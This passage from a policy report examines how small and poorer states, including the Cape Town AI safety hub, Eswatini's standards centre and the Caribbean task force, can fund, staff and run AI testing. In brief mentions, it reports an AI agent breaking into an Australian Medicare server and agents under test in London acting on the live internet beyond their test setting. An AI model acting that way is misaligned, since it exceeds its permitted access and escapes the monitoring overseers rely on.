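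Britain joined AI4D at the Bletchley summit in 2023, when it and Canada announced a second phase worth £38 million. In 2024 they added £20 million to extend the programme to Asia and the Pacific, according to AI4D. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Britain launched three more AI4D projects, and The New Indian Express (2026) reported that they had £58 million in funding. That equals the sum of the two earlier pledges, so the summit probably brought no new money.

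Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) gives a different total in its *Annual Review* (2025), which values the second phase at £63.6 million up to March 2029, including £53 million from Britain. Most of this was still unspent when the review appeared. In the programme's first year the two funders spent £7.5 million on 34 projects and their administration, about as much as the British safety institute's budget for six weeks.

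### How the money reaches a centre

British aid money reaches AI4D's centres through IDRC. One senior official from each funder sits on an executive committee that approves business plans and budgets. A management group from both organisations meets quarterly to track spending and progress, and IDRC's programme officers handle the projects day to day.

Some grants begin with an open call. One call, which closed in September 2025, offered US$100,000 to researchers, start-ups, universities and consortia with AI tools already in use, according to Hub Cymru Africa's *AI4D Innovation Scaling Challenge*. Other centres get follow-on grants after earlier phases, and some large networks pass part of their grant to smaller projects. The funders of the Cape Town hub do not mention a competition in their announcements.

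Before signing a grant, IDRC assesses the risks of working with the host and sets the payment schedule accordingly. It also checks the host's budget, including daily rates and travel. The host, usually a university or a think tank, then does the work and reports its publications, the students it has supported and its meetings with policymakers. The funders compare these results with yearly targets.

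This is a lot of supervision for a small centre. In the Asian part of the programme, each funder now pays for separate budget items so that projects do not need financial approval from both. The change suggests that double approval was a burden in Africa.

### What the Cape Town hub does

UCT and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation with a staff of 13, launched the Hub on 28 September 2025. Jonathan Shock, interim director of the university's AI Initiative, leads it with Rachel Adams, the Global Center's chief executive. The Hub is one of about a dozen AI4D laboratories at African public universities and the first to specialise in policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*.

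The size of the grant is not public. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) mentions only a "multi-year grant", and Julius's *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025) describes plans for three years. AI4D's first-year spending averaged about £220,000 per project, less than the British institute spends on each member of staff. Many projects had only just started, so the average is a crude guide, but it suggests the Hub cannot afford a large testing laboratory.

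UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* gives the Hub four tasks:

- teach African researchers, policymakers and communities to detect and deal with harm from AI
- develop rules and technical tools suited to African conditions
- involve communities in designing them
- help Africans take part in making international rules.

The Hub has also promised open-access research and tools that detect risks in several African languages. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) uses "security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack, whereas the British institute uses the word for dangers that AI poses to the country.

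In the Global Center's annual report for the year to February 2026, the main work under way concerns harm to women and girls. Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and are building a classification and registers of such harms. This work could be useful even without any testing, because a regulator cannot know how often AI systems injure people unless someone collects the cases. In August 2026 UCT listed a master's fellowship in AI governance and harm mapping, which may belong to the same project.

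The annual report's account of the Hub mentions no finished detection tool and no test of an AI system, which was not surprising five months after the launch. The tools will matter more than the meetings, though, because a regulator or newspaper in another country could use them without asking the Hub.

The UCT AI Initiative offers governments rapid research on request, technical help at international safety meetings and support for African delegations. It also proposes risk assessment tools and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It does not name any government that has used these services. But the Hub's leaders have good contacts, since Adams was a lead drafter of the African Union's continental AI strategy.

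### Why it is not a national institute

The Hub could be a national institute despite being based at a university, since Singapore's institute is also a university centre. But a state regulator designated Singapore's centre, and the Hub's founding announcements mention no such decision by South Africa or any other African state. South African regulators have no duty to consult the Hub or respond to its findings, and South Africa has no seat in the international network for the Hub to fill.

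AI4D connects the Hub to the African Union's strategy, in which the Union promises that AI in Africa will promote peaceful and prosperous societies. Anyone can work towards that goal, but working towards it does not authorise the Hub to act for the Union or its members.

The Hub therefore resembles the ACTS institute more than Singapore's. It can publish what it likes and cooperate with any government on the continent, but it cannot penalise a bank or police force that refuses to let its researchers examine a system.

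### Other centres that donors pay for

The Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana is an example of what an AI4D centre can become after a few years. It has developed a framework for responsible AI with Google and the French embassy. Its lead researcher contributed to Ghana's AI strategy, and the FCDO's office in Ghana separately funds more policy work by the lab. The French embassy gave the lab a further €1.03 million.

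The Ghanaian lab has also recorded people from different regions reading the same three English texts, to help researchers study accents. A tester could use such recordings to check whether a bank's voice service understands its customers. But like the Hub, the lab has no official testing role. It mainly trains researchers and develops applications, including an AI-assisted wheelchair.

In Asia, the nearest equivalent is the Asia AI4D Observatory, which Britain and Canada fund for three years from February 2026. *AI4D Archives* describes it as a policy and innovation network that LIRNEasia, a Sri Lankan think tank, runs with three partner organisations. The four organisations will produce evidence and advice for governments in South and Southeast Asia. In Latin America, AI4D supports a health centre that has published arguments for regulating medical AI and created data to help non-specialists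 read fetal ultrasound images.

Neither body is a safety institute in the British or Singaporean sense. Outside Africa, there seems to be no well-documented case of a donor founding a national AI safety institute. Donors have so far preferred to pay for research and policy advice, which a university or think tank can deliver without waiting for a government to change its laws.

### Model risk, deployment risk and African harms

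The Hub's founders believe that global AI safety work neglects the dangers their region faces. At the launch, Shock said that much of this work had focused on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and far less on AI's consequences for peace and security in Africa. He wanted urgent research on surveillance and the labour market, among other subjects.

Orembo argues that tests in London or San Francisco cannot fill this gap because a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still cause harm in countries with different institutions. Safety rules often assume that courts work, that data protection authorities have power and that journalists expose failures. Where these assumptions are wrong, a company transparency report that can have consequences elsewhere may change nothing, and people may be unable to refuse a digital identity scheme or appeal against an automated welfare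 decision.

One of her examples comes from a report by an international scientific panel, presented at the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in some languages. Frontier evaluations rarely cover those languages, so they would miss an error that could kill a patient.

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, had made a broader case the previous August. They found concrete work on safety, accuracy or reliability in only about a quarter of the states they measured, and no dedicated safety institute anywhere in Africa. Their plan calls for:

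- policies that put the human rights of the most vulnerable first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

The evidence of AI harms in Africa is uneven. Segun and colleagues cite fraudsters in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and steal mobile money, and facial recognition systems in Uganda and Zimbabwe that activists fear will be used for political surveillance. They describe their example of lending software that rejects black South African women as anecdotal. These gaps weaken the claim that deployment risks are already worse than frontier risks, but they are also a good reason to fund a centre that measures the harms.

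The usual reply is that frontier risks cross borders. Segun and colleagues agree that these risks are universal but expect their effects to be unequal. They warn that AI coding tools can find weaknesses in poorly protected government websites and that extremist groups could use openly available models. The Medicare breach is evidence that the risks cross borders, because Australia had not chosen to deploy the agent that entered its server. A similar agent could break into a ministry in a poorer country, where fewer people would be watching for it.

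African governments can take frontier risks seriously without testing frontier models themselves, if Britain shares its findings in time. They most need staff who can act on a warning. A new African centre can add more by testing local systems, such as a Ghanaian clinic's translation tool, than by testing frontier models.

The distinction between the two kinds of risk helps divide work, but it is less clear than Orembo suggests. The antibiotic error is a weakness of the model that becomes dangerous when a clinic relies on the translation. The developer could correct the model for everyone who speaks the language, and the clinic could require a nurse to check each dose. A centre that found the error would need to tell both.

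AI4D could start by checking its own products. One is BESHTE, a chatbot from the University of Embu in Kenya that encourages young people to get tested for HIV and answers in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Kenyan urban slang. About 500 young people have used it. A British or American institute is unlikely ever to check its answers in Sheng. The Hub could check them with a few young Kenyans, a doctor and help from the developers, who depend on the same donors.

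### Who chooses the subjects

AI4D's official aims include local leadership, and its centres have some freedom. IDRC has changed the programme in response to an outside evaluation and requests from grantees. Some grantees told the FCDO that Britain's arrival had brought no major change of direction. The Hub's interest in African communities and gendered harms also differs from the British institute's priorities, although Britain provides most of the funding for both organisations.

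Even so, no African government or research centre sits on the executive committee. The funders also choose the measures of success. In 2024–25 the programme counted 22 engagements with senior policymakers, 19 working papers and conference papers, and 11 policies or regulations that its evidence had informed. None of the measures covers independent tests of AI systems that banks, hospitals or ministries already use, so a director with limited staff would have more reason to write another paper than to run such a test.

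AI4D measures its influence on policy by the number of countries whose scores improve on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Global Center, which co-leads the Hub, produces that index with AI4D funding. Researchers in each country collect the data and reviewers check them, so there is no reason to suspect the scores, but an outside measure would be more convincing to the British taxpayers who fund the programme.

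The same closeness appears in the safety agenda. At least 12 of the 25 people who wrote the African agenda paper worked for organisations with AI4D grants. Another worked for IDRC, and Shock was about to become co-leader of the Hub. Their case for an African institute does not depend on who pays them. But few specialists on the continent could have written the paper without some link to AI4D, so the programme has few informed outsiders to criticise it.

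Other donors have their own preferences. A privately funded fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, at about US$20,500 per fellow, is intended to inform the Hub's research direction, according to Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Canada's rules may also limit AI4D's choice of partners in Asia and the Pacific, because public research money cannot go to researchers with ties to organisations on a government list. Good work is still possible, but African priorities have to fit within limits set by the Canadian and British governments.

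### When the grant ends

The Hub's plans cover three years, to about September 2028, and AI4D ends six months later. Britain provides about five-sixths of the programme's funding, so the Hub's future depends heavily on British aid, which ministers are cutting from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income. Bond (2025), the network of British aid charities, expects the FCDO's programme spending to fall from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28.

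Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, looked for digital projects in the FCDO's plans to 2028/29 and found a single line for technology, worth £70 million over three years. The FCDO has not said whether that line includes AI4D. If it does, AI4D will take roughly half of the money. Digital development is also missing from the FCDO's new spending priorities, which are humanitarian aid, health, and climate and nature.

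There is no public sign that the FCDO plans to end AI4D early, but its interest may be shifting. In 2026 it announced a new programme that will use AI to speed up scientific discovery (FCDO, *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*). Ministers may find it easier to present a new medicine as a success than a register of harms.

Donors can also leave suddenly. The American aid agency USAID supported the first edition of the Global Index and agreed to help fund an AI4D computing project, but the US government dismantled the agency in 2025. AI4D survived because it had other funders. Its policy hubs had earlier moved from Swedish and Canadian money to the British-backed phase without a break, so a centre can outlast one donor if another replaces it in time.

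A centre is safer with several donors than with one, but some donors are more suitable than others. The Global Center has worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities and with Meta on AI governance in Africa and the Middle East. If such companies replaced the aid agencies, a centre might hesitate to publish bad results about their products.

A new donor would also tend to choose an organisation that already handles large grants. The FCDO worries that money for AI could overwhelm the few African institutions able to absorb it. UCT now hosts both the Hub and an AI4D computing centre, and the Global Center runs a research observatory as well as the index. Funding such organisations is sensible for a donor that wants to move quickly, but it does little for countries without a strong university.

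### What a host government's money would change

Domestic public funding is also temporary, and Singapore's grant expires in 2027. But Singaporean officials have used their institute's work, so they know what they would lose if the funding ended. British ministers who review AI4D will have to rely on reports from Africa, because they do not regulate banks or hospitals there.

A host government could also give a centre things that donors cannot, such as a right to ask public bodies for information or a regulator with a duty to answer its findings. By Orembo's argument about weak institutions, a register of harms in Cape Town could have as little effect as a company's transparency report if no one can act on it.

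The police and ministries use some of the AI systems that worry African researchers most, including facial recognition. A state-funded centre that needed the government's approval every year might avoid studying these systems. Foreign money protects a centre from its own government, so it can publish awkward findings more easily, but it also exposes the centre to donors' decisions in London.

A government could reduce both risks by paying a few permanent staff under a law that allows them to publish, and letting donors fund projects. The staff would then stay even if a donor left and its project stopped. South Africa could do this with the Hub, but other African governments might be slower to trust a centre that answered to the South African government.

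## Eswatini and the Caribbean: a standards authority and a regional plan

Eswatini has about 1.2 million people, and most Caribbean states have fewer. Countries of this size have few engineers who could test an AI system, and foreign employers can easily outbid their governments for them. Eswatini has added AI to the work of its standards authority, with technical help from Kenya. In the Caribbean, a regional task force published a plan for pooling efforts in July 2026, but governments have yet to put it into practice.

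### A centre inside a standards authority

The Eswatini Standards Authority (ESWASA) is the state body in charge of technical standards. On 27 October 2026 it launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane, the capital, with AICE Africa, an AI training and development organisation from Nairobi. According to allAfrica, ESWASA leads the partnership and contributes its knowledge of standards, while AICE Africa contributes technical work, expertise in AI governance and training.

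The centre's first client is ESWASA itself. Its executive director, Ncamiso Mhlanga, said the authority was "starting with our own internal transformation" before offering services to others. The main project is EswasaOne, an AI platform that will hold information on standards, handle certification and inspection paperwork, and answer questions through a chat interface. It will not test anyone else's AI. But ESWASA will have to decide how often its own chatbot may misstate a safety standard, which would be good practice for judging other people's systems.

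| Part of the plan | Status at the launch |
|---|---|
| Partnership between ESWASA and AICE Africa | In place |
| Changes to ESWASA's own operations | First phase of the work |
| EswasaOne | In development |
| Training for standards officers, auditors, regulators and technical staff | Planned, with help expected from universities |
| Research and testing laboratory | Proposed |
| Shared assessment methods and an African AI Standards Baseline Report | Planned as work of the laboratory |
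| Certification services | To be explored |
| AI Safety and Standards Summit in Mbabane | Planned for July 2027 |

The centre is not yet an AI safety institute. Its parent is a state body, but it does not evaluate AI systems, and neither allAfrica nor The Standard mentions a duty to advise ministers. They also don't give its staff numbers or the laboratory's opening date.

### AICE Africa and the missing budget

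AICE stands for Artificial Intelligence Centre of Excellence. John Kamara, its chief executive, founded it with the data scientist Claire Matuka and two others in September 2020, according to *Putting Africa on the AI World Map*. The Milken Institute, an American think tank, dates it to 2019 in its biography of him, *John Kamara*. AICE's early work had little to do with testing. TechMoran's *Artificial Intelligence Centre Of Excellence Meet to build Capacity* (2021) reported that it wanted to train 1,000 AI engineers in three years and help create a market worth $1.4 billion. That deadline passed in early 2024, and the reports of the Eswatini launch do not mention how many engineers AICE trained.

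Kamara is also chief AI futurist at Equity Group, a Kenyan banking group, and founded a studio that creates start-ups. He presumably knows more about how banks use AI than most standards officers do. But an African testing centre should examine lending software, among other systems, and Equity was already using AI for credit scoring in 2021. Its banks are in East and Central Africa, so the conflict of interest is remote for now. It would become more direct if the centre began to certify companies across the continent.

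The launch reports mention no donor or budget. ESWASA may be paying from its ordinary income, or AICE may be contributing staff time, hoping to earn fees for training and advice later. Donors already pay for related work in Eswatini. The EU and GIZ, the German development agency, are helping the government write a national data policy, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU proud to support Eswatini in developing national data policy* (EEAS, 2026). That project is separate from the centre, but the same donors would be obvious candidates to fund the laboratory if it needed money.

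Kamara's stated aim is to make Africa less dependent on outside institutions to evaluate the AI systems it uses. For Eswatini, this partnership replaces distant institutions with one in Nairobi, which has more reason to care about African languages and conditions. The partnership will reduce the country's dependence only if ESWASA's own staff learn to do the work.

### What the two standards require

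The centre plans to use two international standards, both published in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its own development or use of AI. A bank that wanted to meet the standard would have to:

- decide which of its activities and AI systems the management system covers
- adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it
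- assess the risks of its AI systems, and their likely effects on individuals and society
- choose measures against those risks from a list of 38 controls, and justify leaving any out
- train its staff and keep records
- audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct what went wrong.

ISO/IEC 23894 covers one part of this, risk management, by adapting an older general standard to AI. The bank would look for possible sources of harm, such as training data that leaves out rural customers, estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, and decide which ones to reduce. It would repeat this as the system or its use changed. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only advice, so nobody can certify a company against it, but a company can use it to carry out the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

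### Why a certificate is not a test

To certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, outside auditors read its documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. If they are satisfied, they issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years with a shorter audit each year. A tester, by contrast, gives an AI system questions or tasks and grades its responses.

A clinic in Eswatini might use a chatbot that answers patients in siSwati. An auditor would check that someone was responsible for the chatbot, that the clinic had considered who it might harm, and that the clinic logged complaints and acted on them. If nobody had complained, the clinic could pass the audit even though the chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine. A tester with 200 siSwati questions and a nurse to mark the answers would probably find the mistake, but would not learn whether the clinic would notice a new one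 after the supplier updated the model.

A good auditor might ask why the clinic had tested the chatbot only in English. The audit could then lead to a test, but the clinic would have to run it, and the auditor would not need to know siSwati or medicine. Auditing is therefore a more realistic first job for ESWASA than testing. It also resembles work that standards bodies already do and requires no access to the model.

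allAfrica lists three conditions for certification: validated methods of assessment, qualified staff and suitable accreditation, which is a formal check on the certifier. For management systems, the first condition is within reach, because a further international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set rules since 2025 for the bodies that audit them. Certifying an AI system itself is much harder. The laboratory is supposed to assess systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. But neither of the two standards the centre has named contains a pass mark for a chatbot or a lending model, so the laboratory would have to write its own tests or borrow them.

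The centre also plans to help businesses adopt AI, and it may certify them too. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, a certifier may not advise clients on those systems. If a related organisation gave the advice, the certifier should usually wait at least two years before certifying the client. So if AICE advised a bank in 2027, ESWASA should not normally certify it before 2029. A large country has enough consultants and certifiers to keep the two jobs separate, but Eswatini may have only this one centre, so the partners will have to choose which organisations to advise and which to certify.

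### The Caribbean task force

The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), an intergovernmental body in Port of Spain, coordinates the region's policy on telecommunications and digital technology. It announced a Caribbean AI Task Force on 18 July 2025 in *CTU Launches Caribbean AI Task Force* (2025). The University of the West Indies' *The UWI & Caribbean Partners Launch Landmark AI Framework* (2026) dates the resolution behind the Task Force to October, so the formal mandate may have come after the launch. The Task Force had a year to draft recommendations for shared AI policies.

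The Caribbean AI Task Force had 36 members, by the university's count. Craig Ramlal, who runs the university's Artificial Intelligence Innovation Centre in Trinidad, was chair, and Christopher Reckord, who heads Jamaica's national AI task force, was vice chair. Other members came from ministries, regulators, the CTU's staff, universities, IBM and the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. The task force's *Final Report* (2026) lists officials or regulators from only six of the 15 member states of CARICOM, the Caribbean Community: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Grenada, Guyana, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago. The other nine governments may have commented on the interim version, but they would have to adopt a plan that none of their own officials helped to write.

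The final report names no funder. The university says that the ITU and the CARICOM Secretariat supported the work, but does not say whether the support included money. The Task Force presented its report at a forum on 23 and 24 July 2026. The forum's main sponsor was an organisation called World Digital Governance, and one of the organisation's founding members gave the keynote speech. The president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity that makes grants for AI projects, was a member of the Task Force, but nothing suggests that the foundation paid for the work.

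### Seven recommendations

The seven recommendations cover infrastructure, governance, the economy, skills, public services, disasters and the region's voice abroad. The governance recommendation would affect testing most. The Caribbean AI Task Force wants CARICOM to agree on a common framework based on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, with minimum standards for openness, risk classification and government purchasing. Before a public body used an AI system, someone would have to check whether it worked equally well across Caribbean languages, dialects and groups of people.

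That is a sensible priority, because speech and language models perform measurably worse on Caribbean English and Creole languages than on the dialects their developers trained them on. The international network's joint tests have not covered any Creole. ParlAmericas, an organisation of parliaments across the Americas, reports that work has begun on AI tools trained on Caribbean parliamentary records, including the region's dialects and accents. This work may soon provide some test material, since recordings of debates with accurate transcripts would be well suited to testing speech recognition.

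The Task Force wants compatible privacy laws, so that countries can share data across borders, and a study of shared computing facilities. Eleven of the 15 CARICOM states have passed data protection laws, but several of these laws are not fully in force. Trinidad and Tobago passed its act in 2011 and still has no working regulator, and St Vincent and the Grenadines has never brought its 2003 privacy act into force. A regional AI framework could stall in the same way, since each parliament would have to turn it into law and each government would have to hire people to apply it.

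On skills, the Task Force recommends basic AI training for large numbers of people, applied courses at the region's universities and a few advanced scholarships. Governments would first find out which skills are lacking in at least six groups, from ministers to researchers. The scholarships matter most for testing, but many skilled people leave the Caribbean, and scholarship holders will probably leave too if they have no suitable job to come back to. A shared technical body could offer a few such jobs.

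### A shared body, but which one?

The Task Force asks governments to assign oversight and coordination to an existing regional body, "rather than necessarily creating a new one", because policies last longer in institutions that outlive governments. It does not propose a Caribbean AI safety institute by name. Elsewhere it mentions the CTU, the Caribbean Development Bank and IMPACS, CARICOM's agency for crime and security, as possible places to pool regulatory staff and carry out joint risk assessments that no single state could afford.

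These three bodies know about telecommunications, lending and crime, but testing AI would be new to all of them. CARICOM's regional standards organisation, CROSQ, would be the closest counterpart to ESWASA, but the Task Force mentions it only as a partner in agreements with other small states and regions to recognise each other's standards.

Ramlal's centre at the University of the West Indies is another candidate. It opened in December 2025, and the university calls it the largest AI centre in the Caribbean. Governments could designate it, as Singapore designated a university centre, and give a regional body the role Singapore gave its regulator. The Task Force already lists the centre first among institutions that could anchor publicly funded AI research. Because the Task Force's chair runs the centre, governments should get independent advice before choosing it.

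None of this has a cost estimate or a timetable. Our Today's *Four Jamaicans appointed to Caribbean AI task force* reported that the Task Force would deliver model legislation and support pilot projects, and in December 2025 the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU) promised a detailed implementation plan. The final report contains neither a draft law nor a costed plan. The Task Force says costs and financing are for the institutions that will do the work. That is a fair division of responsibility, but no one has instructed those institutions to begin. At the July forum Nigel Cassimire, the CTU's deputy secretary-general, asked for "financing models that help make pilot projects sustainable and scalable", according to The Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026).

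### What governments have adopted

The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Caribbean launches regional AI framework to guide digital future* (2026) described a newly launched set of recommendations as the region's first AI framework. When the report appeared, CARICOM had no joint AI instrument, and in early 2026 no member state had adopted a national AI strategy.

In September Andrew Wheatley, Jamaica's minister for science and technology, was still arguing for a joint framework. He told a conference of Commonwealth parliamentarians in Ocho Rios that "one coordinated CARICOM position" would carry more weight in international talks than 15 separate ones. He repeated the Task Force's view that the framework should rest on the UNESCO recommendation, and called for cooperation on data protection, infrastructure and Caribbean languages, according to the Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries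 Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026). The argument for a single position is strong at the UN, where CARICOM countries have 14 votes, one for every member except Montserrat, a British territory, but it is weaker in dealings with AI companies, which care more about market size.

Jamaica, Saint Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines and Suriname joined Latin American countries in signing the Santiago Declaration on AI in October 2023. Delegations from Barbados, Jamaica and St Vincent and the Grenadines attended the June 2026 summit that adopted the Declaration of Santo Domingo and endorsed a plan for 2026 and 2027, according to EIN Presswire's *Caribbean Voices Shape the Future of Ethical AI at Regional Summit* (2026). These texts set out shared principles but do not create or fund a Caribbean body. UNESCO's policy roadmap for the Caribbean favoured a regional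 approach in 2021, according to slides from the Caribbean Telecommunications Union. In the five years since, the region has produced roadmaps and recommendations but no binding agreement.

Meanwhile, Jamaica is moving ahead alone. Its task force was to finish a draft national AI policy by November 2026, according to the Jamaica Information Service's *AI Task Force to Develop Draft Policy By November* (2026). On 15 November the prime minister, Andrew Holness, announced that the government had approved a memorandum with a group of investors to explore building AI infrastructure. The Gleaner's *Jamaica to explore establishment of AI infrastructure, MOU signed with overseas investors* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

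Jamaica has good reason not to wait for regional rules, because its public servants already use AI tools without a formal policy. But a national policy written first may be hard to align with those rules later. As a way round this, The Gleaner's editorial *Regulating AI* (2026) asked Wheatley in September to widen the mandate of Jamaica's task force to include work towards a joint CARICOM project, which the newspaper had called for three years earlier. It also asked him to publish the task force's advice to the cabinet on the government's own use of AI.

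### One country or fifteen

The Eswatini centre needed one state authority and one outside partner to agree. It could start with existing staff, and if ministers support it, its findings could be used in national standards. It could concentrate on siSwati and English, the country's two official languages. A Caribbean body would have to decide whether to begin with Haitian Creole, which has by far the most speakers, or with the languages of the states that funded the body.

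The Eswatini centre will be vulnerable because it will be very small. If AICE Africa withdrew, or two or three trained officers left for jobs in Johannesburg, the technical work could stop. Few organisations in the country use AI heavily enough to want a certificate, so auditors would get little practice and fee income would be low. The partners seem to recognise this, because they plan regional cooperation from the start and want to offer services to businesses elsewhere in Africa.

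Pooling would help most with these problems. The English- and Dutch-speaking Caribbean has about 7.1 million people, according to surveys, slightly more than Singapore. A joint body would still have much less money than Singapore's institute, but it could recruit from the whole region and keep its testers busy. Ramlal similarly told the forum that the "minimum viable scale" for the Caribbean was regional. The region has pooled scarce skills before. Eight small economies share the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, and the Caribbean Examinations Council sets school examinations for most of the English-speaking countries.

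Both of those institutions depend on treaties or formal agreements, which take years to negotiate. They also show that a shared body does not need every CARICOM state as a member. Three or four governments that wanted to test AI systems in their health services could agree on one method and let others join later. The Task Force has also recommended that governments share the results of their public-service pilots across CARICOM, which they could do without a treaty. If Jamaica tested a speech system for its clinics, Grenada could reuse the method with its own recordings.

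Eswatini could also share some of the work with its neighbours. It has no national accreditation body and uses SADCAS, a service in Botswana that it shares with about a dozen other southern African countries. ESWASA could train its own auditors and write its own siSwati tests, and neighbouring standards bodies could help pay for the laboratory. The summit in July 2027 would be a good time to ask them.

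## What a small state can pay for, staff and test

A country of 1.2 million people, about the population of Eswatini, would have roughly £1.15 million a year for AI safety if it spent as much per resident as Britain spends on its institute. That would pay for five specialists at British salaries, with some money left for outside help. Five people could do much of what a small state needs, but they could not test unreleased frontier models, and the country might struggle to find five people with the right skills.

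### Money, staff and access compared

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds the British institute. Its research plans allocated £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, though The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no period for spending it. The other bodies have far less money or have published no budget.

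| Body | Money a year | Staff | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (October 2026) | £60–66 million, before the extra £120 million | More than 100 technical staff | Yes, by voluntary agreement |
| Australia (November 2026) | About A$7.5 million | No public figure | None promised |
| Singapore (October 2026) | About S$10 million, including privacy research | Perhaps a dozen testers | No priority access |
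| Germany (October 2026) | Not settled | Staff from two agencies | No public agreement |
| Malaysia (July 2026) | No public figure | No public figure | No public agreement |
| Kenya (December 2026) | None announced | None | None |
| African Hub, Cape Town (2026) | Donor grant of unknown size | No public figure | None |
| Eswatini centre (October 2026) | No public figure | No public figure | None |
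| Caribbean plan (July 2026) | No costing | None | None |

None of these bodies seems to publish what it spends on computing.

Singapore spends about as much per resident on its AI safety institute as Britain does (97p and 96p), although Singapore's grant also funds other work. Australia spends about 14p. The American centre's $10 million comes to about 2p per American, but the United States also has the AI companies and a large standards agency.

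A budget of $10 million is a fair guess at what is typical for an institute in a rich country, but it is not the average. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives it as the average for the new institutes, along with a few dozen staff, and cites no source. The Center for Strategic and International Studies had described similar figures as typical in 2024. When Araujo and colleagues listed the early institutes' funding that year, only the American one had $10 million. Others had one-off sums, such as €46.5 million to set up the EU AI Office, or had published nothing. In 2026 the yearly budgets of the institutes in Britain, the United States, Singapore, Canada and Australia average about $24 million, because Britain's is so large, and their median is about $8 million. A country of 1.2 million people spending at Britain's rate per person would have about a seventh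 of the $10 million.

### A budget for 1.2 million people

Britain has about 69 million residents, so £66 million comes to 96p each. At that rate, a country of 1.2 million people would have £1.15 million. At Britain's planned £60 million a year, it would have £1.04 million, or about £1.57 million if the British government spreads the extra £120 million over four years. At Australia's rate, it would have only £170,000.

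A comparison by population also ignores how poor a country is. By World Bank estimates for 2024, Britain's economy was worth about $3.6 trillion and Eswatini's about $5 billion. If Eswatini spent the same share of its national income on an institute as Britain does, it would spend about £90,000 a year. A budget of £1.15 million would take a share about 13 times larger. Barbados, with a much higher income per person, could afford it more easily.

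The table below estimates the cost of a team of five at two average salaries. The first, £40,000, assumes local recruitment and would probably be a high public salary in Eswatini. The second, £100,000, is near the middle of the £65,000 to £145,000 range that the British institute offered most technical recruits in its 2025 job advertisements. Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, was $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The table uses an overall computing price of £4 per million tokens because agents mostly reread earlier text, which is charged at a discount. The remaining figures are assumptions.

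| Yearly cost | Local pay | British pay | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | £200,000 | £500,000 | Five people |
| Pensions, payroll taxes and similar costs | £60,000 | £150,000 | 30 per cent of salaries |
| Graders, translators, nurses and other part-time experts | £60,000 | £60,000 | 4,000 hours at £15 |
| Computing | £40,000 | £40,000 | 6 billion tokens, plus eight rented processors for 1,000 hours at £2 an hour each |
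| Secure room and equipment | £100,000 | £100,000 | Separate computers, controlled entry and outside security checks |
| Travel, training and legal advice | £80,000 | £80,000 | Allowance |
| Office, accounts and reserve | £60,000 | £60,000 | Allowance |
| **Total** | **£600,000** | **£990,000** | |

Both totals fit within £1.15 million but not within £170,000 or £90,000. A poor state that wanted a staff of five would therefore have to make AI safety a much higher priority than Britain does, or find a donor for most of the cost. At local pay, £90,000 would employ one specialist and leave some money for travel.

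### Costs that stay the same

The number of specialists a team needs depends on how many subjects it covers. Someone who tests whether a model can break into a computer network needs the same training in Mbabane as in London, and cannot also be the team's expert on biological weapons or health care. Experienced people are scarce everywhere. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey in which only 37 per cent of self-described algorithm auditors had ever taken part in an audit. Britain's institute attracts experienced people for less than they could earn in industry, and Mint reports that many of its staff took a pay cut to join. A small state would be asking them to accept lower pay and, in most cases, to work on less interesting models.

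Secure facilities don't cost a small state much less either. A team that handles patients' records or a ministry's software needs controlled computers, however few patients there are. The £100,000 in the table would cover that kind of work, but not a laboratory for unreleased models or dangerous biological material, which needs vetted staff and constant monitoring. After agents under test in London acted on the live internet in July 2026, a developer would have good reason to ask about monitoring first.

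An access agreement takes time on both sides. The state needs lawyers and a secure channel, and its staff must sign non-disclosure agreements. The developer must assign engineers to answer questions. It would do roughly the same work for a country of one million people as for a country of 69 million, but would get less in return from the smaller country.

Computing costs depend on the test. *More compute, more capability*, from the British institute (AISI), reports how much models improve when they can work for longer. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

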